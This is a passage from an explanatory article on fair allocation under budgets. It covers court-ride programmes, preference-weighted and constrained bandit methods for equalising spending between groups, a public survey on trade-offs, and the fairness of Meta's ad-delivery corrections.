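An efficient programme would give rides to clients whose chance of attending court rises most per dollar. This favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheap. In Santa Clara County, Vietnamese clients tend to live further away than white clients. Using records of 22,283 cases, the researchers estimated that with a budget of about $80,000, such a programme would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. They assumed rides cost $5 a mile and everyone who gets one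 attends.

Closing such a gap can reduce the total number of rides. Suppose a programme has $1,000, and a ride costs $10 for people in a nearby group and $25 for people in a distant group of the same size. Suppose also that many people in both groups would miss court without a ride. Spending everything on the nearby group pays for 100 rides. Spending $500 on each group pays for 50 nearby rides and 20 distant ones, or 70 in total. Giving each group the same number of rides cuts the total to 56. The choice between equal spending and equal rides, which are different kinds of parity, therefore affects how many people get to court.

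### Choosing between outcomes

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues don't fix a rule such as equal spending in advance. They ask what people would give up for more equal spending, then find the best policy for that preference. In a simple version, the policy maximizes

$$\text{share who attend}-\sum_g\lambda_g\,\big|\text{spending per client in }g-\text{spending per client overall}\big|$$

within the budget. The number $\lambda_g$ states how much attendance a smaller gap is worth. At $\lambda_g = 0.004$, narrowing one group's gap by a dollar is worth as much as raising attendance by 0.4 percentage points. A standard optimization method finds the best policy within seconds for 1,000 types of client. If the only choice is whether to offer a ride, the best policy ranks the clients in each group by benefit per dollar and uses a separate cutoff for each group.

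An invented population in the paper shows what is at stake. Two groups of equal size attend court equally often without help, but rides help one of them, the target group, less. Each ride costs the same, and there are enough for a third of the clients. The formulas for this population imply the following results:

| Rule | Target group given rides | Other group given rides | Extra appearances per 100 clients |
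|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 10% | 56% | 10.1 |
| Mild preference for parity | 22% | 44% | 9.9 |
| Equal shares, with rides going to those they help most in each group | 33% | 33% | 9.3 |
| Lottery among all clients | 33% | 33% | 5.7 |

The mild preference more than doubles the target group's share and loses about 2% of the extra appearances. Full parity loses about 8% if the programme still chooses carefully within each group. A lottery gives the same parity between groups but loses 43%. Setting β to 0 in the coupon example has the same drawback, because it equalises chances by ignoring the platform's information about who should get what.

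The researchers surveyed 136 Americans, chosen to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. The survey described a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live further from the courthouse on average and so cost more to drive there. Respondents saw a chart of how many people would avoid jail under different divisions of the rides and chose the division they preferred. The researchers varied the order of the options to limit its influence.

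The vast majority of survey respondents were willing to give up some efficiency so that Black clients would get more rides. Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients on average, but views varied widely within each party. Democrats more often wanted Black clients to get more than half. The survey was small and hypothetical, and its respondents weren't the clients who needed rides, so it is better evidence that people disagree than of how the rides should be divided.

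For real decisions, the researchers suggest showing officials pairs of possible outcomes and working out λ from their choices. They also warn that US law sometimes forbids allocating resources by race, in which case a programme might have to use neighbourhood or income instead.

A preference of this kind doesn't guarantee any particular result. In simulations with the county's data and an average budget of $5 per client, a learning method that maximized only attendance spent $3.36 less than the average on each Vietnamese client. With λ at 0.004, the shortfall was still $2.21. Someone who considers that too large has to raise λ and check the shortfall again.

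### Learning within a budget and group limits

The alternative is to set the largest acceptable gap directly. Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues (2023), in *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*, take up the court-ride problem and require a learning system to satisfy two kinds of limit at once:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T c_t\le T B,\qquad \big|\text{average spending on group }g-\text{average spending overall}\big|\le\tau\ \text{ for every group }g.$$

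Here $c_t$ is what the system spends on person $t$, $B$ is the average budget per person and $\tau$ is the largest gap allowed. The system has to learn how much rides help different people while keeping to these limits.

The method gives each limit a shadow price and adjusts it as spending goes on. If a group has received too little, the price on that gap rises and acts as a bonus for spending on that group and a penalty for spending on everyone else.

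Strict group limits are hard to meet because, even if a system treats everyone alike, chance makes average spending on two groups differ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of people. Earlier methods for people described by continuous measurements, such as distance from court, could only handle limits of about $1/T^{1/4}$ or looser. With 10,000 people, and ignoring constants, this is 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the most the system can spend on a person. The new method can handle about 0.01, which is close to the difference expected by chance.

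Chzhen and colleagues prove that the method stays within all the limits with high probability, provided that some policy could meet slightly tighter limits. Its total benefit then falls short of the best policy's by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$. The guarantee includes large constants, so it is not very informative for short programmes.

Prices must also rise fast enough to keep spending within the limit. The method starts with small price steps and doubles them whenever spending gets too far ahead. In a simulation based on the court-ride example, a fixed step of 0.01 led to overspending. The adaptive version started at 0.01, doubled the step twice and stayed at 0.04.

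The method requires each person's group before each decision, and the size of each group in the population. A shop that doesn't record its customers' race or income couldn't use it to equalize spending between racial or income groups.

### A weight that only the platform sets

Meta has also applied VRS to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement doesn't cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement declared as each type in turn. Black users received 60–65% of the showings without VRS, 43–44% in all three repetitions when the advertisement was declared as housing, and 55–60% when it was declared as employment or credit. In the employment and credit runs, the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing. This is only one advertisement, but the results suggest that Meta's correction was much weaker where no court could enforce a target.

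A platform that adopted the fairness weight would have even more freedom, because the OPLS paper doesn't specify which gap the weight should close or how small the gap should become. A platform could set β to 0.5 and call its coupons fairer, even though user 3 gains almost nothing from this in the coupon example. To check such a claim, an outsider would need to know who received which coupon and what the platform earned at other weights. For housing advertisements, Guidehouse had the equivalent data on recipients but not on earnings.

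Letting people choose a value of β would not be enough either, because some of the best options don't correspond to any value of β. One is the coin toss, which gives every user the same average discount as β = 0 but loses less revenue. If Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' method were applied to coupons, people would compare discounts and revenue directly, and the coin toss would be among the choices.
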